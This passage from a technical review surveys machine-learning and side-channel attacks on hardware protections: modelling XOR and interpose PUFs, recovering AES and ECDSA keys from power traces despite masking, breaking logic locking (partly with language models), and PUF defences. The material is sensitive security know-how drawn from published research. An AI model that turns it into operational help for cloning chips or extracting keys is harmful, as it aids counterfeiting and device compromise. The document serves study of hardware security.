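Rührmair and colleagues put the stability of a 64-stage arbiter PUF at about 95% when the temperature varies by 45 °C and the voltage by 2%. If each chain has an error rate $e$ of 5%, an XOR of four chains repeats about 83% of its responses, an XOR of eight repeats 72%, and an XOR of ten repeats 67%. Adding more chains moves the figure closer to 50%, the level expected from random responses.

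The server has to tolerate the extra errors. With eight chains, a genuine device would disagree with the server's records on about 28% of the bits. An impostor with a 90% accurate model of the original responses would disagree on only 10%, so it would match the records better than the real device.

In 2014, Rührmair and Sölter described a race between circuit designers and attackers using machine learning, since the effort of the known attacks and the instability of the PUF both grow exponentially with the number of chains. They thought the designers were ahead, because lengthening the chains makes the attack harder without making the responses less stable. They estimated that an XOR PUF with eight chains of 512 stages was stable enough to use and beyond the reach of existing attacks, but cautioned that this might be too optimistic. Designers can also measure each chain repeatedly and take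 a majority vote. Wisiol, Graebnitz and colleagues later proved that, in theory, enough votes can make an XOR PUF with any number of chains stable.

### Why unstable responses give the chains away

The estimate applied to attackers who use each CRP once. A different kind of attack in 2015 changed that assessment by exploiting the noise.

A response flips between repetitions when the race inside the chip was nearly a tie. By repeating a challenge several times, an attacker can therefore learn roughly how large the weighted sum is, as well as its sign. This merely makes a plain arbiter PUF easier to model, but it undermines the design of an XOR PUF, whose output becomes unstable whenever any one of its chains is close to a tie. A good model of one chain predicts which challenges bring that chain close to a tie, and the output flips more often on those challenges than on others, whatever the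 remaining chains do. The attacker can therefore test a model of one chain without having modeled the rest, and so learn the chains one at a time. The total effort is then the sum of the effort for each chain instead of the product.

In *The Gap Between Promise and Reality* (2015), Becker reported that the number of responses needed in such an attack grows only linearly with the number of chains, and concluded that plain XOR PUFs "cannot be used in practice, regardless of the parameters used". Adding chains to defeat ordinary modelling also makes the responses less stable, and this attack exploits that instability.

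The same paper describes the first cloning of a commercial product with a strong PUF, a radio tag that costs a few cents and is sold for access control, for payment and to protect medicines and luxury goods from counterfeiting. The tag has a single 64-stage arbiter chain. It scrambles each challenge in four ways, runs all four versions through the chain and returns the XOR of the results, producing 256 bits per authentication. Data from four authentications, which took less than 200 milliseconds, were enough to model the tag with ordinary machine learning. An emulator costing under 25 dollars could then pass for the tag. Becker also showed that the tags would have been vulnerable if their maker had configured them as a type of XOR PUF then thought secure.

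The system depended on modelling from the start. The manufacturer measured each tag's delays, encrypted them and stored them on the tag so that shops and other verifiers could check it without an online database. A verifier with the decryption key calculated the expected response in software. Each such verifier therefore had a working software clone of every tag it could check, and the tags were unclonable only as long as the key stayed secret.

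In *A Low-Dimension High-Fidelity Reliability Representation for Reliability-based Machine Learning Modeling*, Li and Zhuang (2024) compared the later attacks in this family on 20 simulated PUFs of each type. The strongest attack used a neural network that learned the responses and their stability together.

| Simulated XOR PUF | CRPs | Average accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 chains | 30,000 | 93% | 1 min |
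| 8 chains | 100,000 | 94% | 2 min |
| 10 chains | 300,000 | 95% | 6 min |
| 12 chains | 500,000 | 95% | 25 min |
| 16 chains | 1.5 million | 95% | 50 min |

Adding ten chains raised the number of CRPs needed fiftyfold. This growth is faster than the linear growth of Becker's attack, because the network does not learn the chains one by one, but it is still mild. With 5% errors per chain, a 16-chain PUF would reproduce only 59% of its own responses, so the table includes unaided XOR PUFs larger than any a designer could use. The CRP counts somewhat understate the attacker's work, because each challenge has to be repeated many times.

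Li and Zhuang then tested the attacks on hardware, where they were less successful. They built ten-chain XOR PUFs on FPGAs that measured each response several times internally and reported the majority, which hides most of the instability. With five votes and a million CRPs, the best attacks succeeded 90% of the time. They succeeded 10% of the time with 20 votes and never with 50. Querying each challenge a thousand times did not help. The remaining instability was still measurable, and Li and Zhuang suspected that the input format kept the network from using this information well. A coarser format raised the success rate to 40% at 20 votes and 5% at 50. They report that a better format they designed for the purpose also broke PUFs with many votes, so the earlier failure at 50 votes was a limit of the particular attacks.

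In the ordinary protocol, the server never uses a challenge twice, so an eavesdropper sees each response only once. To repeat a challenge, an attacker must query the device directly, which its owner can do unless the chip prevents it.

### What power and timing add

An XOR hides the individual chains' answers from anyone who sees only the output, but the chip still has to compute them. Suppose four chains feed the XOR and the chip draws slightly more power for each arbiter that settles on 1. The output shows only whether the number of ones is odd or even, but the power measurement may reveal the number itself. If it is zero or four, the attacker knows every chain's answer. Otherwise the number still helps in training, because a model that has one chain right predicts it better than chance. Timing can also help, because the response time depends on the same delays as the response and so carries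 information about their size.

*Efficient Power and Timing Side Channels* (2014) introduced the first power and timing side-channel attacks on PUFs. They targeted XOR arbiter PUFs and Lightweight Secure PUFs, until then the most trusted members of the arbiter family. *Combined Modeling and Side Channel Attacks* reports that combining side channels with machine learning made it possible to attack both designs at sizes that had previously been too large. The principle is the same as with unstable responses. The attacker finds a physical quantity that depends on each chain separately, so the search no longer has to get all the chains right at once.

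These attacks require more access than the others because they use power measurements. An attacker can collect CRPs over a network connection, and anyone who can query the device can collect repeated CRPs, but measuring power requires instruments and physical access to the chip. The chip's owner has that access, but a remote thief rarely does.

### The interpose PUF

By the late 2010s, a new design had to withstand both ordinary modelling and reliability-based attacks. *The Interpose PUF* (2019), which Phuong Ha Nguyen and colleagues first circulated in 2018, proposed a design meant to resist both while remaining small and stable. The design consists of two XOR arbiter PUFs, an upper and a lower one. The upper PUF receives the challenge and produces one bit, which the chip inserts among the lower PUF's challenge bits. Only the lower PUF's response leaves the chip.

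The arbiter formula shows why the hidden bit should make the PUF harder to model. A challenge bit enters the products of all the stages before it, so changing the hidden bit reverses the sign of all those inputs. An attacker who doesn't know the bit therefore can't tell what inputs the lower chains received. The attacker also can't see the upper chains' responses, and Nguyen's group argued that reliability-based attacks could not model those chains accurately.

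The Interpose PUF's designers claimed that a PUF with $k_\text{up}$ upper and $k_\text{down}$ lower chains would be about as hard to model as an XOR PUF with $k_\text{down} + k_\text{up}/2$ chains. That claim held until 2020, when *Splitting the Interpose PUF* (Wisiol, Mühl and colleagues, 2020) showed how to model the two halves separately, without using reliability. This cut the computing time to roughly that for an XOR PUF with as many chains as the larger half. A PUF with six chains in each half is therefore about as hard to model as a six-chain XOR PUF, rather than the nine-chain one given by the designers' formula. Three of the original designers, Nguyen, Marten van Dijk and Rührmair, co-wrote the paper. The attacks took between a few seconds and a few days, and the hardest cases required "considerable, but realistic, numbers of CRPs" (Wisiol, Mühl and colleagues, 2020).

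Reliability-based attacks followed, contrary to the original argument. In Li and Zhuang's comparison on simulated chips, a method by Johannes Tobisch and colleagues used 200,000 CRPs and two hours to model a PUF with one upper and eight lower chains at 88% accuracy. The neural network needed 360,000 CRPs but reached 95% in ten minutes. It needed 3 million CRPs and six hours for a PUF with eight chains in each half. On FPGAs, the best attacks on the one-and-eight design succeeded 85% of the time with five internal votes and 20% of the time with 20 votes. Success rates were similar for ten-chain XOR PUFs.

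### Neural networks and unfamiliar designs

Unlike logistic regression, a neural network does not need a formula for the design it attacks, because its layers of simple units can approximate almost any relation between input and output, given enough examples. In 2022 Nils Wisiol and colleagues compared the recent attacks on equal terms. *Attacking Delay-based PUFs with Minimal Adversarial Knowledge* (Fei, Millwood and colleagues, 2024) reports that the comparison highlighted the promise of neural networks and produced a new attack on XOR PUFs made of feed-forward chains. The attack worked when the loops were in the same places in every chain, but it failed against even moderately sized "heterogeneous" versions, where the loops' positions differ between chains.

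Fei and colleagues studied how little an attacker needs to know about the target PUF. Most published networks are built for one PUF design and size, so the attack fails if the attacker guesses either wrong. Their own network contains several small subnetworks, which they call experts, and a gate that learns how to weight them. It has the same structure for every target and receives only CRPs. They tested it on a laptop against older attacks that they had rebuilt, and for each attack they looked for the number of CRPs at which it predicted every randomly chosen PUF with over 90% accuracy. The table gives their results for simulated XOR PUFs. The last column gives the share of its own responses that such a PUF would repeat if each chain had 5% errors, calculated with the formula given earlier.

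| Chains | Logistic regression | Network by Mursi and colleagues | Network by Fei and colleagues | Responses repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8,000 | 8,000 | 8,000 | 90.5% |
| 3 | 20,000 | 24,000 | 24,000 | 86.5% |
| 4 | 30,000 | 120,000 | 80,000 | 82.8% |
| 5 | 260,000 | 240,000 | 240,000 | 79.5% |
| 6 | 3 million | 1.6 million | 800,000 | 76.6% |
| 7 | 20 million | 4 million | 2.4 million | 73.9% |

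Knowing the formula helps the attacker for PUFs with up to four chains. Beyond that, logistic regression needs roughly seven to twelve times as much data for each extra chain, and the general network about three times as much. With seven chains, the network reached over 98% accuracy in under 20 minutes. Growth by a factor of three is still exponential, so each extra chain adds more work for the attacker than for the designer. But the PUF becomes too unreliable after a few chains, and a few million CRPs are not hard to collect. In Becker's first measurements, the commercial tag gave 256 bits every 53 milliseconds. At that rate, 2.4 million responses take a little over eight minutes. Becker thought it realistic for an attacker to collect billions.

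The figures for six chains also show how much extra data can reduce computing time. Rührmair and colleagues succeeded with 200,000 CRPs, but restarts brought their time to 31 hours. Fei and colleagues used the same method with 15 times as many CRPs and finished in under a minute. Faster hardware must account for some of the difference, but the restart formula predicts that the additional CRPs would shorten the attack anyway.

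The results were similar on real hardware. Fei and colleagues used CRPs that Mursi's group had recorded from FPGAs. They predicted 92.56% of the responses for PUFs with four chains using 40,000 CRPs, 95.21% for five chains using 160,000, 94.56% for six using 560,000, and 93.38% for seven using 1.6 million. Each attack took at most a minute. A real chip can also be easier to predict than its simulation. When Fei's group built their own PUFs without taking care over the layout, the PUFs gave one of the two responses about 55% of the time, a small bias that a hurried manufacturer might let pass, and 600,000 CRPs were then enough to predict PUFs with seven chains.

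Their attack on heterogeneous feed-forward PUFs was, to their knowledge, the first to be published. The data were simulated and the targets small:

- two chains with one loop each: 160,000 CRPs, over 98% accuracy, under 2 minutes;
- two chains with two loops each: 400,000 CRPs, over 95%, under 2 minutes;
- three chains with one loop each: 640,000 CRPs, over 98%, under 10 minutes.

The same network also predicted simulated interpose PUFs with accuracies above 96%, taking up to an hour. It needed 320,000 CRPs for three chains in each half, 800,000 for four and 2 million for five, while an XOR PUF with five chains had required 240,000. So an attacker who uses a general tool, and not the 2020 method that splits the design, still has to collect about eight times as much data because of the interposed bit.

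A PUF that resists one attack may still be vulnerable to another. A network that Aseeri and colleagues designed for seven chains predicted a six-chain PUF with 98% accuracy but a five-chain PUF with only 50%, which is no better than guessing. A tester who relied on that network would wrongly conclude that five chains are safer than six. Tests can also overstate an attack's success. In the published code of CalyPSO, an evolutionary attack from 2024, Fei and colleagues found CRPs that appeared in both the training data and the test data, so they had reservations about its results.

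### The position in 2026

In *Modeling of Physical Unclonable Functions (PUF)*, Ferens, Dushku and Kosta (2025) reviewed 222 papers, mostly from 2013 to 2024, and listed 281 PUF implementations and 275 attempts to model one. About 89% of the attempts used machine learning, and slightly more than half treated the PUF as a black box. Another 12% combined a formula with side-channel information, which in the review includes reliability.

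Many of the listed designs have no known successful attack, but Ferens and colleagues call it an "illusion" that many secure PUFs exist. Designers usually test a new PUF against the standard attacks, which often fail because they cannot be sensibly applied to it. Attacks tailored to one design are rare, partly because hardly anyone would use the design. When researchers have developed such attacks, they have broken supposedly protected PUFs. Ferens and colleagues also doubt that a strong PUF can have independent responses, because a limited number of components can't produce unlimited randomness. There will always be some relation between the responses that a model can learn, and the practical question is how many CRPs it needs to do so.

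In Karimian's view (August 2026), the neural networks substantially extend what attackers can do in practice against XOR, feed-forward and interpose PUFs.

There is less evidence about commercial products. Fei and colleagues note that very few strong PUFs are in use, in part because attacks have outpaced countermeasures and discouraged designers. Becker's tag remains the clearest case of a commercial device. The other silicon results come from PUFs that researchers built themselves, mostly on FPGAs, and the largest designs in the tables exist only in simulation. Papers also define success differently. Li and Zhuang required 85% accuracy, Fei and colleagues required 90%, and Rührmair and colleagues asked whether the model was more consistent than the chip. The last criterion is the most relevant to a server that has to distinguish the model from the chip.

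Fei and colleagues fairly object that the usual threat model gives the attacker unlimited CRPs, expert knowledge and a known target, while a real network can limit the rate of queries, detect intruders and mix in false responses. A PUF that an expert can model in a laboratory may therefore still deter an opportunist. However, they assume that the attacker has no physical access to the device, so their objection is weak when the attacker owns the chip and can query it for months.

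## Learning attacks on stored keys and other hardware protections

Modelling attacks fail against a chip that signs with a key from fuses (tiny links that the factory sets permanently) or from a weak PUF, because the chip releases no responses to learn from. An arbiter PUF can be modelled because its responses all depend on the same few weights. The bits of a well-generated key are independent, so knowing 255 of them would not help an attacker predict the 256th. Köylü, Reinbrecht and colleagues (2023) write in *A Survey on Machine Learning in Hardware Security* that learning attacks "nearly made the strong PUFs useless" and that some researchers turned to weak PUFs for authentication instead.

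A key derived from a weak PUF can still leak through a side channel while the chip computes with it, and Karimian warns that leakage from the derivation step can let an attacker bypass otherwise secure protections. Once the chip signs something with the key, it is about as exposed as a key stored in fuses.

### Recovering a key from power measurements

In the usual learning attack, called a profiled attack, the attacker has a copy of the target device to practise on. The attacker records the copy's power use while it computes with known secrets. Each recording, called a trace, is a list of thousands or millions of measurements, and its label is the value of one byte at some point in the computation. The attacker trains a neural network to estimate the probability of each of the byte's 256 possible values from a trace, then runs the network on traces from the target. *Interpreting Emergent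 Features in Deep Learning-based Side-channel Analysis* (2025) notes that this closely matches supervised learning, with profiling as the training and the attack as the test.

Working one byte at a time makes the problem small. A 128-bit key for AES, the standard cipher for bulk data, has 16 bytes, so the attacker has to rank 16 lists of 256 candidates instead of searching $2^{128}$ keys. AES also uses the same key for many blocks of data, so the evidence adds up. If $x_t$ is the $t$-th trace, $p_t$ the known input byte, and $v(p_t, g)$ the value that the chip would have computed if the key byte were $g$, the score of the guess $g$ is

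$$S(g) = \sum_{t} \log P_\theta\big(v(p_t, g) \mid x_t\big).$$

Suppose the network is nearly useless and gives the correct value a probability of 1/128 on every trace, and every other value about 1/256. Each trace then doubles the odds of the correct value against any given wrong value, so after 20 traces those odds are about a million to one.

A training device is harder to obtain than it may seem. Owning a thousand identical AI chips doesn't automatically provide one, because each chip hides its own key and an attacker can't label traces without knowing the key used to produce them. However, Köylü and colleagues describe a 2019 study by Timon that needed no training device. It trained a network for each possible guess and kept the guess on which training went best.

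The network also has to work on a different chip from the one it was trained on. The manufacturing variation that makes PUFs possible also gives each chip slightly different traces. Training on several devices helps. The 2025 survey *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures* reports that a system called X-DeepSCA, trained on four devices, reached over 99.9% accuracy on all four test devices, enough to attack an AES implementation from a single trace.

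Designers defend against these attacks in two main ways. Hiding makes the useful signal harder to find, for example by adding random delays or an irregular clock. Masking splits each secret into random shares, so that an attacker needs all of them. A chip can replace the secret byte $s$ with a random byte $u$ and the combination $s \oplus u$. Each is uniformly random on its own, so the power the chip uses to process either one alone doesn't depend on $s$. The attacker's network has to find the two places in the trace where the shares leak and combine the leaked information. *Pay Attention to Raw Traces* calls finding such places by hand arguably the most challenging part of a practical attack on a masked device whose design the attacker doesn't know. It instead proposes a network that takes the whole trace as input.

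### Signing keys

Attestation depends on signatures, and these are harder to attack than AES in one respect. The common signature scheme ECDSA, which uses elliptic curves, draws a fresh secret number $k$ for each signature. The chip multiplies a fixed point on the curve by $k$ to get a number $r$, and then computes

$$s = k^{-1}(h + r\,d) \bmod n,$$

where $h$ is the hash of the message, $d$ the private key and $n$ a public constant. The signature is the pair $(r, s)$. The attacker sees each $k$ in use only once, so evidence about it can't accumulate over many traces. On the other hand, one complete $k$ is enough. The formula rearranges to $d = r^{-1}(s\,k - h) \bmod n$, in which everything except $k$ is public. In a toy case with $n = 23$, $h = 5$, $r = 9$ and $s = 17$, anyone who learns that $k = 4$ can calculate that $d = 7$. Partial knowledge of $k$ from several signatures also suffices,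 with the help of a mathematical technique called lattice reduction.

The most detailed published test is *Generalized Power Attacks against Crypto Hardware using Long-Range Deep Learning* (Bursztein, Invernizzi and colleagues, 2023), in which a Google team attacked four versions of ECDSA on the NXP K82F, a microcontroller with a dedicated cryptographic accelerator. All four ran in constant time, so their timing revealed nothing. Three also masked $k$. One added a 256-bit random number, one divided by a 128-bit random number, and one did both. These masks were all at least half the length of $n$, which earlier work had considered safe. The team trained on one chip and tested on 8,192 traces from another. Random guessing would get a byte right 0.4% of the time.

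| Masking of $k$ | Training traces | Training time, one GPU | First byte right | Last byte right | First byte right, masks unknown in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57,344 | 1 h | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Additive | 194,544 | 24 h | 78.8% | 93.0% | 0.3% |
| Multiplicative | 122,880 | 48 h | 66.2% | 11.3% | 22.8% |
| Both | 122,880 | 150 h | 8.6% | 0.4% | no result given |

When the masks were not secret, masking slowed the attack but did not stop it. Across the four versions, the network recovered the top four bits of $k$ with 72% to 96% accuracy, which Bursztein and colleagues report was enough for lattice reduction to recover the full private key. They believe they were the first to show that masks of this strength could fail in this way. The attack may have done poorly against combined masking because it had too little data, since accuracy began to rise only beyond 100,000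 training traces.

The last column is closer to the situation of a buyer attacking a chip. In the other columns, the network was trained using the values of the random masks, which a chip's designers can obtain but its buyer normally cannot. Without those values, the attack on additive masking did no better than guessing, while the attack on multiplicative masking still partly worked.

Other conditions also favoured the attack. The microcontroller ran from a 7.37 MHz crystal, its firmware did nothing but the curve arithmetic, and a signal marked the start of each operation. Even so, collecting each data set took weeks or months. The team attacked research implementations rather than products, so its results don't show that any chip on sale is vulnerable. An AI accelerator does many things at once and would be a much noisier target. The principle still applies however noisy the target is,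 and Bursztein and colleagues list remote attestation among the features an attacker could bypass with secrets recovered from a side channel.

The computation required has since fallen sharply. Gohr, Laus and Leander (2026), in *Robust Single-Trace Full-Key Extraction from Million-Point Traces With Cross-Implementation Transfer*, trained one network for the same four data sets in minutes on a single GPU. It recovers complete 256-bit shares from single raw traces, where the Google network recovered a few bytes. The network marks the places in a trace where a bit seems to leak, and a simple decoder then puts the marked bits in order. Earlier networks had tried to learn both tasks together. Because the new network doesn't depend on a leak's position, it performed almost as well after the traces were shifted by up to 61% of their length, and it transferred between data sets without retraining.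 Hiding by misalignment would therefore do little against such an attack. Training a network to recognise shares still requires traces with known shares.

These attacks also require less skill than they used to. In *A Simple Transformer Pipeline for Full-Key Side-Channel Attacks on Uncropped Datasets*, Gammell and Roy (2026) adapted only the input and output layers of a standard transformer, the type of network behind language models. On three public collections of traces, it performed about as well as earlier, more specialised attacks after at most 3.34 hours of training on one GPU. They have released the code and the trained weights. Newer cryptography is also vulnerable. In *Avengers assemble! Supervised learning meets lattice reduction*, Fouque, Marion and colleagues (2025) use a single power trace to attack key generation in Kyber, an encryption scheme designed to withstand quantum computers.

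### Whether learning beat the older statistics

The standard before deep learning was the template attack. For each candidate value $c$, the attacker calculates the average trace $\mu_c$ at a few chosen moments and a matrix $\Sigma_c$ that describes how the noise at those moments varies together. The best guess for a new trace $x$ is the value that makes it most probable under a Gaussian distribution:

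$$\hat{c} = \arg\max_{c}\; \mathcal{N}(x;\, \mu_c, \Sigma_c).$$

If the noise is Gaussian, the chosen moments contain all the leakage and there is plenty of data, a neural network cannot improve on templates. The first attempts with machine learning supported this. Köylü and colleagues report that a support vector machine in 2011 and a small neural network in 2013 brought no significant improvement over templates. In 2016 Maghrebi and colleagues got better results with deep networks on AES implementations with various levels of protection. But in 2018 Picek and colleagues found that when data were scarce or very noisy, simpler methods such as random forests could match or beat convolutional networks, which were designed for images.

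Machine learning has outperformed template attacks on long, misaligned or masked traces, where the template's assumptions fail, but it has no consistent advantage elsewhere. Its larger contribution may be to save labour. Template attacks need an expert to select the relevant moments in the traces and align them, whereas Bursztein and colleagues fed traces straight from the oscilloscope into their neural network. In one case, they estimated that automatically tuning the network to a new target cost under $2,500 in rented computing.

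Some reported successes are not real. *Is it Really Broken?* (Rousselot, Heydemann et al., 2026) re-examined a recent attack on ASCADv2, a public set of traces from an AES implementation with both masking and shuffled operations. The attack was supposedly the best yet and had passed the usual test, in which the correct key rises to the top of the ranking as more traces are added. The paper proved that the network had learned nothing from the power measurements. Some of the values it had to predict were more common than others, and the scoring method turned that bias into an apparent success. Claims of success against strong countermeasures therefore need a check that the network fails when the traces contain no information.

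### Reading and copying an SRAM PUF in the laboratory

Physical attacks on weak PUFs do not rely on machine learning. To copy one microcontroller's SRAM pattern onto another, researchers read the first chip from the faint light its transistors emit when they switch, and edited the second with a focused ion beam. Mispan and colleagues report that a second group, led by Nedospasov, used a scanning laser to read start-up patterns on two microcontrollers with features of about 600 and 300 nanometres. Both groups first had to remove the packaging and thin the silicon from behind. The laser method has worked on features down to 180 nanometres and would need special lenses to reach about 60. Leading AI chips have smaller features than these published results cover, but newer equipment might be able to read them. Another experiment wore out transistors in a commercial SRAM chip until its cells no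 longer started up in their original pattern. This destroys the chip's identity without revealing it, and a regulator might find it hard to distinguish from an ordinary failure. All of these attacks require work on each chip, so they scale poorly.

### Logic locking

Logic locking protects a chip's design rather than its identity. A company that uses an outside factory must give it the netlist, the full list of logic gates and the wires between them, which the factory could copy or alter. The company can add gates that make the circuit work correctly only with a secret key, and load the key into protected memory after the chips come back. In the simplest version, the designer cuts a wire carrying the bit $x$ and inserts an XOR gate with a key bit $b$, so that the wire carries $x \oplus b$. If $b = 0$, the circuit behaves as before, and if $b = 1$, the bit flips. If the designer wants the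 correct key bit to be 1, they use an XNOR gate instead, which inverts the XOR output.

The type of gate gives away the key bit, so designers run the locked netlist through software that rearranges the gates without changing what they compute. But the software follows regular rules, which a model can learn. An attacker can easily produce training examples by locking any number of circuits with known keys.

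Some attackers have a working chip and can compare its outputs with those of the locked netlist, while others have only the netlist. Attackers with a chip could already defeat the early locks without machine learning, by using solvers for logical formulas. *Logic Locking at the Frontiers of Machine Learning* (Sisejkovic, Reimann and colleagues, 2021) compares learning attacks for both groups of attackers. The table lists four of these attacks and a later one, MuxLink. ISCAS-85 and ITC-99 are collections of test circuits from 1985 and 1999. Guessing would get half the key bits right.

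| Attack | Needs data from a working chip | Test circuits | Key length in bits | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAIL | No | ISCAS-85 | 4–192 | 67–74% |
| SnapShot | No | ISCAS-85, ITC-99, a RISC-V processor core | 64 | 58–82% |
| BOCANet | Yes | ISCAS-85, Trust-Hub | 32–256 | 89–100% |
| SURF | Yes | ISCAS-85 | 4–192 | 91–99% |
| MuxLink | No | ISCAS-85, ITC-99 | 64–512 | 97% on average |

A fifth attack in the comparison, GNNUnlock, learns to recognise the gates that belong to the lock and removes them, instead of looking for the key. It targets locks built to withstand the solvers, and it succeeded on every circuit tested.

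Designers responded with locks meant to reveal nothing a learner could use. These locks use multiplexers, switches that pass on the signal from one of two wires depending on a key bit. Designers choose the wires so that each is equally likely to be the true one. SnapShot's accuracy on such locks fell to about 50%. *MuxLink* (Alrahis, Patnaik and colleagues, 2021) then showed that this protection was only local. Its neural network treats the circuit as a graph and learns from the unlocked wires which gates tend to be connected. It then estimates which of the two candidate wires better fits its surroundings. On 64 locked designs it recovered 96.87% of the key bits on average, and it did better on larger circuits because the lock disturbs a smaller part of them.

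An attack that recovers 97% of the bits can still fail to recover the whole key. If errors were independent, an attack with this accuracy would recover a full 64-bit key about 13% of the time and a full 256-bit key about once in 3,400 tries. But a thief may not need every bit. For one family of locks, Alrahis and colleagues simulated the ISCAS-85 circuits with the recovered keys, and only 3.39% of the output bits differed from the original.

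Language models can now guess some keys without any special training. Efe, Uludag and Karpuzcu (2026), in *Verified Netlist-to-RTL Recovery with LLM Agents*, locked three small circuits of 43 to 882 gates with 8-bit and 16-bit XOR keys, which are much shorter than real keys. GPT-6.1-sol gave the complete key in 69 of 120 replies, while two Claude models did so in 6 of 150. For the smallest circuit, GPT-6.1-sol found a 16-bit key from the netlist alone in 9 of 10 replies, whereas a random guess has a 1 in 65,536 chance of being right. On locked versions of two unpublished designs, which it can't have memorised, it found the key in 27 of 80 replies. An attacker without a working chip or the original design can't tell the right guesses from the wrong ones. Getting the same key repeatedly doesn't show that it is right, since one Claude model gave the same wrong key in all ten replies.

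The main result of Efe and colleagues applies to an attacker who already has a netlist. Their system divides the netlist into functional blocks, has language models rewrite each block as readable code, and accepts only code that a formal tool proves equivalent to the gates. It recovered the design in 17 of 21 combinations of model and design, compared with 6 when the models received the whole netlist at once. The largest design the final version recovered had 4,909 gates. When a circuit was locked, the system recovered only the locked version, with its key inputs still in place.

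The test circuits weaken much of this evidence. Chhotaray, Labowski and Shrimpton (2026), in *Bad Benchmarks and a Fourier-Analytic Framework*, found that no lock can hide most circuits in ISCAS-85 and another old collection, MCNC, because their functions are simple enough to learn approximately from inputs and outputs. Newer test circuits resist this better. A lock that failed on ISCAS-85 may therefore have failed because of the circuit, and even a lock that held was tested on circuits unlike those in a modern chip. The finding does less to explain MuxLink's success, since that attack relies on how gates connect and not on what the circuit computes. Locking also has a poor record regardless of the benchmarks used, as the paper notes that efficient attacks have broken nearly all of the practical schemes of the past 15 years.

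Breaking a circuit's lock affects attestation only indirectly. The key that activates the circuit is separate from the key that signs reports, and recovering the first does not reveal the second. But breaking the lock would make the design easier to understand, which would help a factory insert a hidden alteration.

### Random-number generators

The other protections depend on unpredictable numbers. A chip needs them to create its private key, to mask its computations and to choose $k$ for every ECDSA signature. A faulty random number generator can be as damaging as a leaked key, because an attacker who can predict $k$ for one signature can calculate the private key $d$ from that signature. Predicting a few bits of $k$ in each of several signatures may be enough.

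Standard statistical tests of random number generators look for particular defects, such as too many ones or repeated patterns. A learned test trains a neural network to predict the next bit from a long stretch of output, and with enough data it can detect small effects. On a million bits it wasn't trained on, chance alone moves the network's accuracy by about 0.05 percentage points from 50%, so a network that is right 50.2% of the time has almost certainly found a real pattern. Finding no pattern is much weaker evidence, because a generator that expands a short secret seed by sound cryptography will pass any feasible test, yet anyone who knows the seed can predict all of its output. A clean result therefore can't show that a factory or a chip designer has no copy of the seed.

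The false positive on ASCADv2 was in effect an accidental test of this kind. The network detected a departure from uniformity that its developers had missed, though in values calculated during encryption, not in a generator's raw output. The attacks on ECDSA bypass the generator. Bursztein and colleagues drew every byte of $k$ and of the masks independently and uniformly, and their network still recovered parts of $k$ from the chip's power consumption while it processed $k$.

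The table sets these protections beside strong PUFs, where a learner has the easiest task.

| Protection | What a learner must observe | Access needed | Strongest public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong PUF | Challenges and responses | Listening in on or querying the device | Becker cloned a commercial radio tag after four authentications |
| Key from a weak PUF, before use | Nothing that it can learn from | An opened chip and a specialised laboratory | Physical cloning of an SRAM PUF with 600-nanometre features, described by Mispan and colleagues |
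| Signing key in use, from fuses or a weak PUF | Power traces, normally with labelled ones from a similar device | Instruments on the chip, and usually a training device with known secrets | Bursztein and colleagues recovered private keys from masked ECDSA on a microcontroller; Gohr and colleagues extracted complete shares from single traces |
| Logic locking | The locked netlist | A role in manufacturing, or reverse engineering of a chip | Alrahis and colleagues recovered 97% of key bits on old test circuits |
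| Random-number generator | A long run of output | A way to read the output, or values derived from it | Indirect: Rousselot and colleagues traced a supposed AES attack to a bias in calculated values |

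## Defences against modelling and how resistance is tested

Designers of strong PUFs have mostly responded to modelling attacks by withholding data from the attacker. Ferens and colleagues list 281 implementations, about 65% of which surround the PUF with extra logic that makes it harder to model. The logic conceals the challenge in 29% of designs, the response in 23% and both in 11%. Most of these designs are for cheap networked devices, whose attackers usually see only messages, whereas a chip's owner can see much more.

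### Hiding the response

The most thorough defence passes each response through a cryptographic hash before it leaves the chip. The attacker then never learns whether an individual bit was +1 or −1, and cannot improve a model step by step, because a model that gets 127 of 128 bits right produces a digest as wrong as one from a random guess.

PUF responses are noisy, and one flipped bit changes the digest, so the chip has to correct errors before hashing, as it does when it rebuilds a key from a weak PUF. Ganji and Tajik (2020), in *Physically Unclonable Functions and AI*, point out that the helper data used for this correction are public and inevitably leak some information about the responses. A chip with circuits for error correction and hashing could derive a key from a weak PUF instead, so the strong PUF no longer needs much less circuitry than the alternative.

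The raw response still exists inside the chip, where an owner acting as the attacker can look for it. Ganji and Tajik cite a power side-channel attack on an arbiter PUF protected by PRESENT, a small block cipher. Some researchers doubt that attackers can measure power and timing accurately enough in practice, though an owner with a laboratory has the best chance. A fully invasive attack can alter the circuit and disable any countermeasure. Hashing still helps, because these physical attacks cost far more than collecting CRPs and the owner has to repeat much of the work on every chip.

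### Limiting how many CRPs leave the chip

Under a lockdown protocol, the device releases new responses only with the server's permission, so an attacker can't query it freely. This limit helps only if an attack needs more responses than the server releases. By the 2013 formula, about 160 response bits are enough to predict a 64-stage arbiter PUF with 80% accuracy. A single 256-bit authentication exposes more than that, so no usable limit protects a plain arbiter PUF.

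An XOR PUF with seven chains can release more CRPs before an attacker can model it, since the general neural network described earlier needed 2.4 million. A chip that returned 128 bits every hour would exceed that number, releasing 3.4 million CRPs in a three-year working life. With one check a day it would release only 140,000. That schedule is safe only if nobody finds an attack that needs far fewer CRPs, and the requirement for this PUF has already fallen from the 20 million that logistic regression needed.

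The device also needs a record, in non-volatile memory, of what it has released. An outsider can't change that record, but the owner can try to reset it or make the chip skip the check, so the limit is only as strong as the chip's protection against tampering.

### Concealing or selecting challenges

A chip can also alter the public challenge before applying it. For example, the chip and the server can run the same pseudorandom generator, so that neither has to send the real challenge. An attacker then sees the responses but not the challenges that produced them. This requires the chip and the server to share a secret or state, and if that secret is a stored key, the chip could have used it to sign a message directly. An owner who extracts the secret can work out the real challenges and model the chip as usual.

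Ferens and colleagues describe a rarer and cheaper method, which they call data poisoning. It leaves the CRPs visible to an attacker but selects ones that mislead a learner. It gives little protection against an owner who can query the device with other challenges.

Researchers have modelled several protected designs, as these results from the review show.

| Protected design | What it does | CRPs in the attack | Accuracy |
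|---|---|---|---|
| Response inversion | Conceals responses | 5,000 | 95.7% |
| Slender PUF | Conceals challenges and responses | 64,000 | about 93% |
| Selective CRPs | Chooses CRPs that mislead a learner | 90,000 | about 95% |
| Noise bifurcation | Conceals which response belongs to which challenge | 500,000 | 92% |
| Lockdown | Conceals challenges and restricts queries | 4.8 million | 98.1% |

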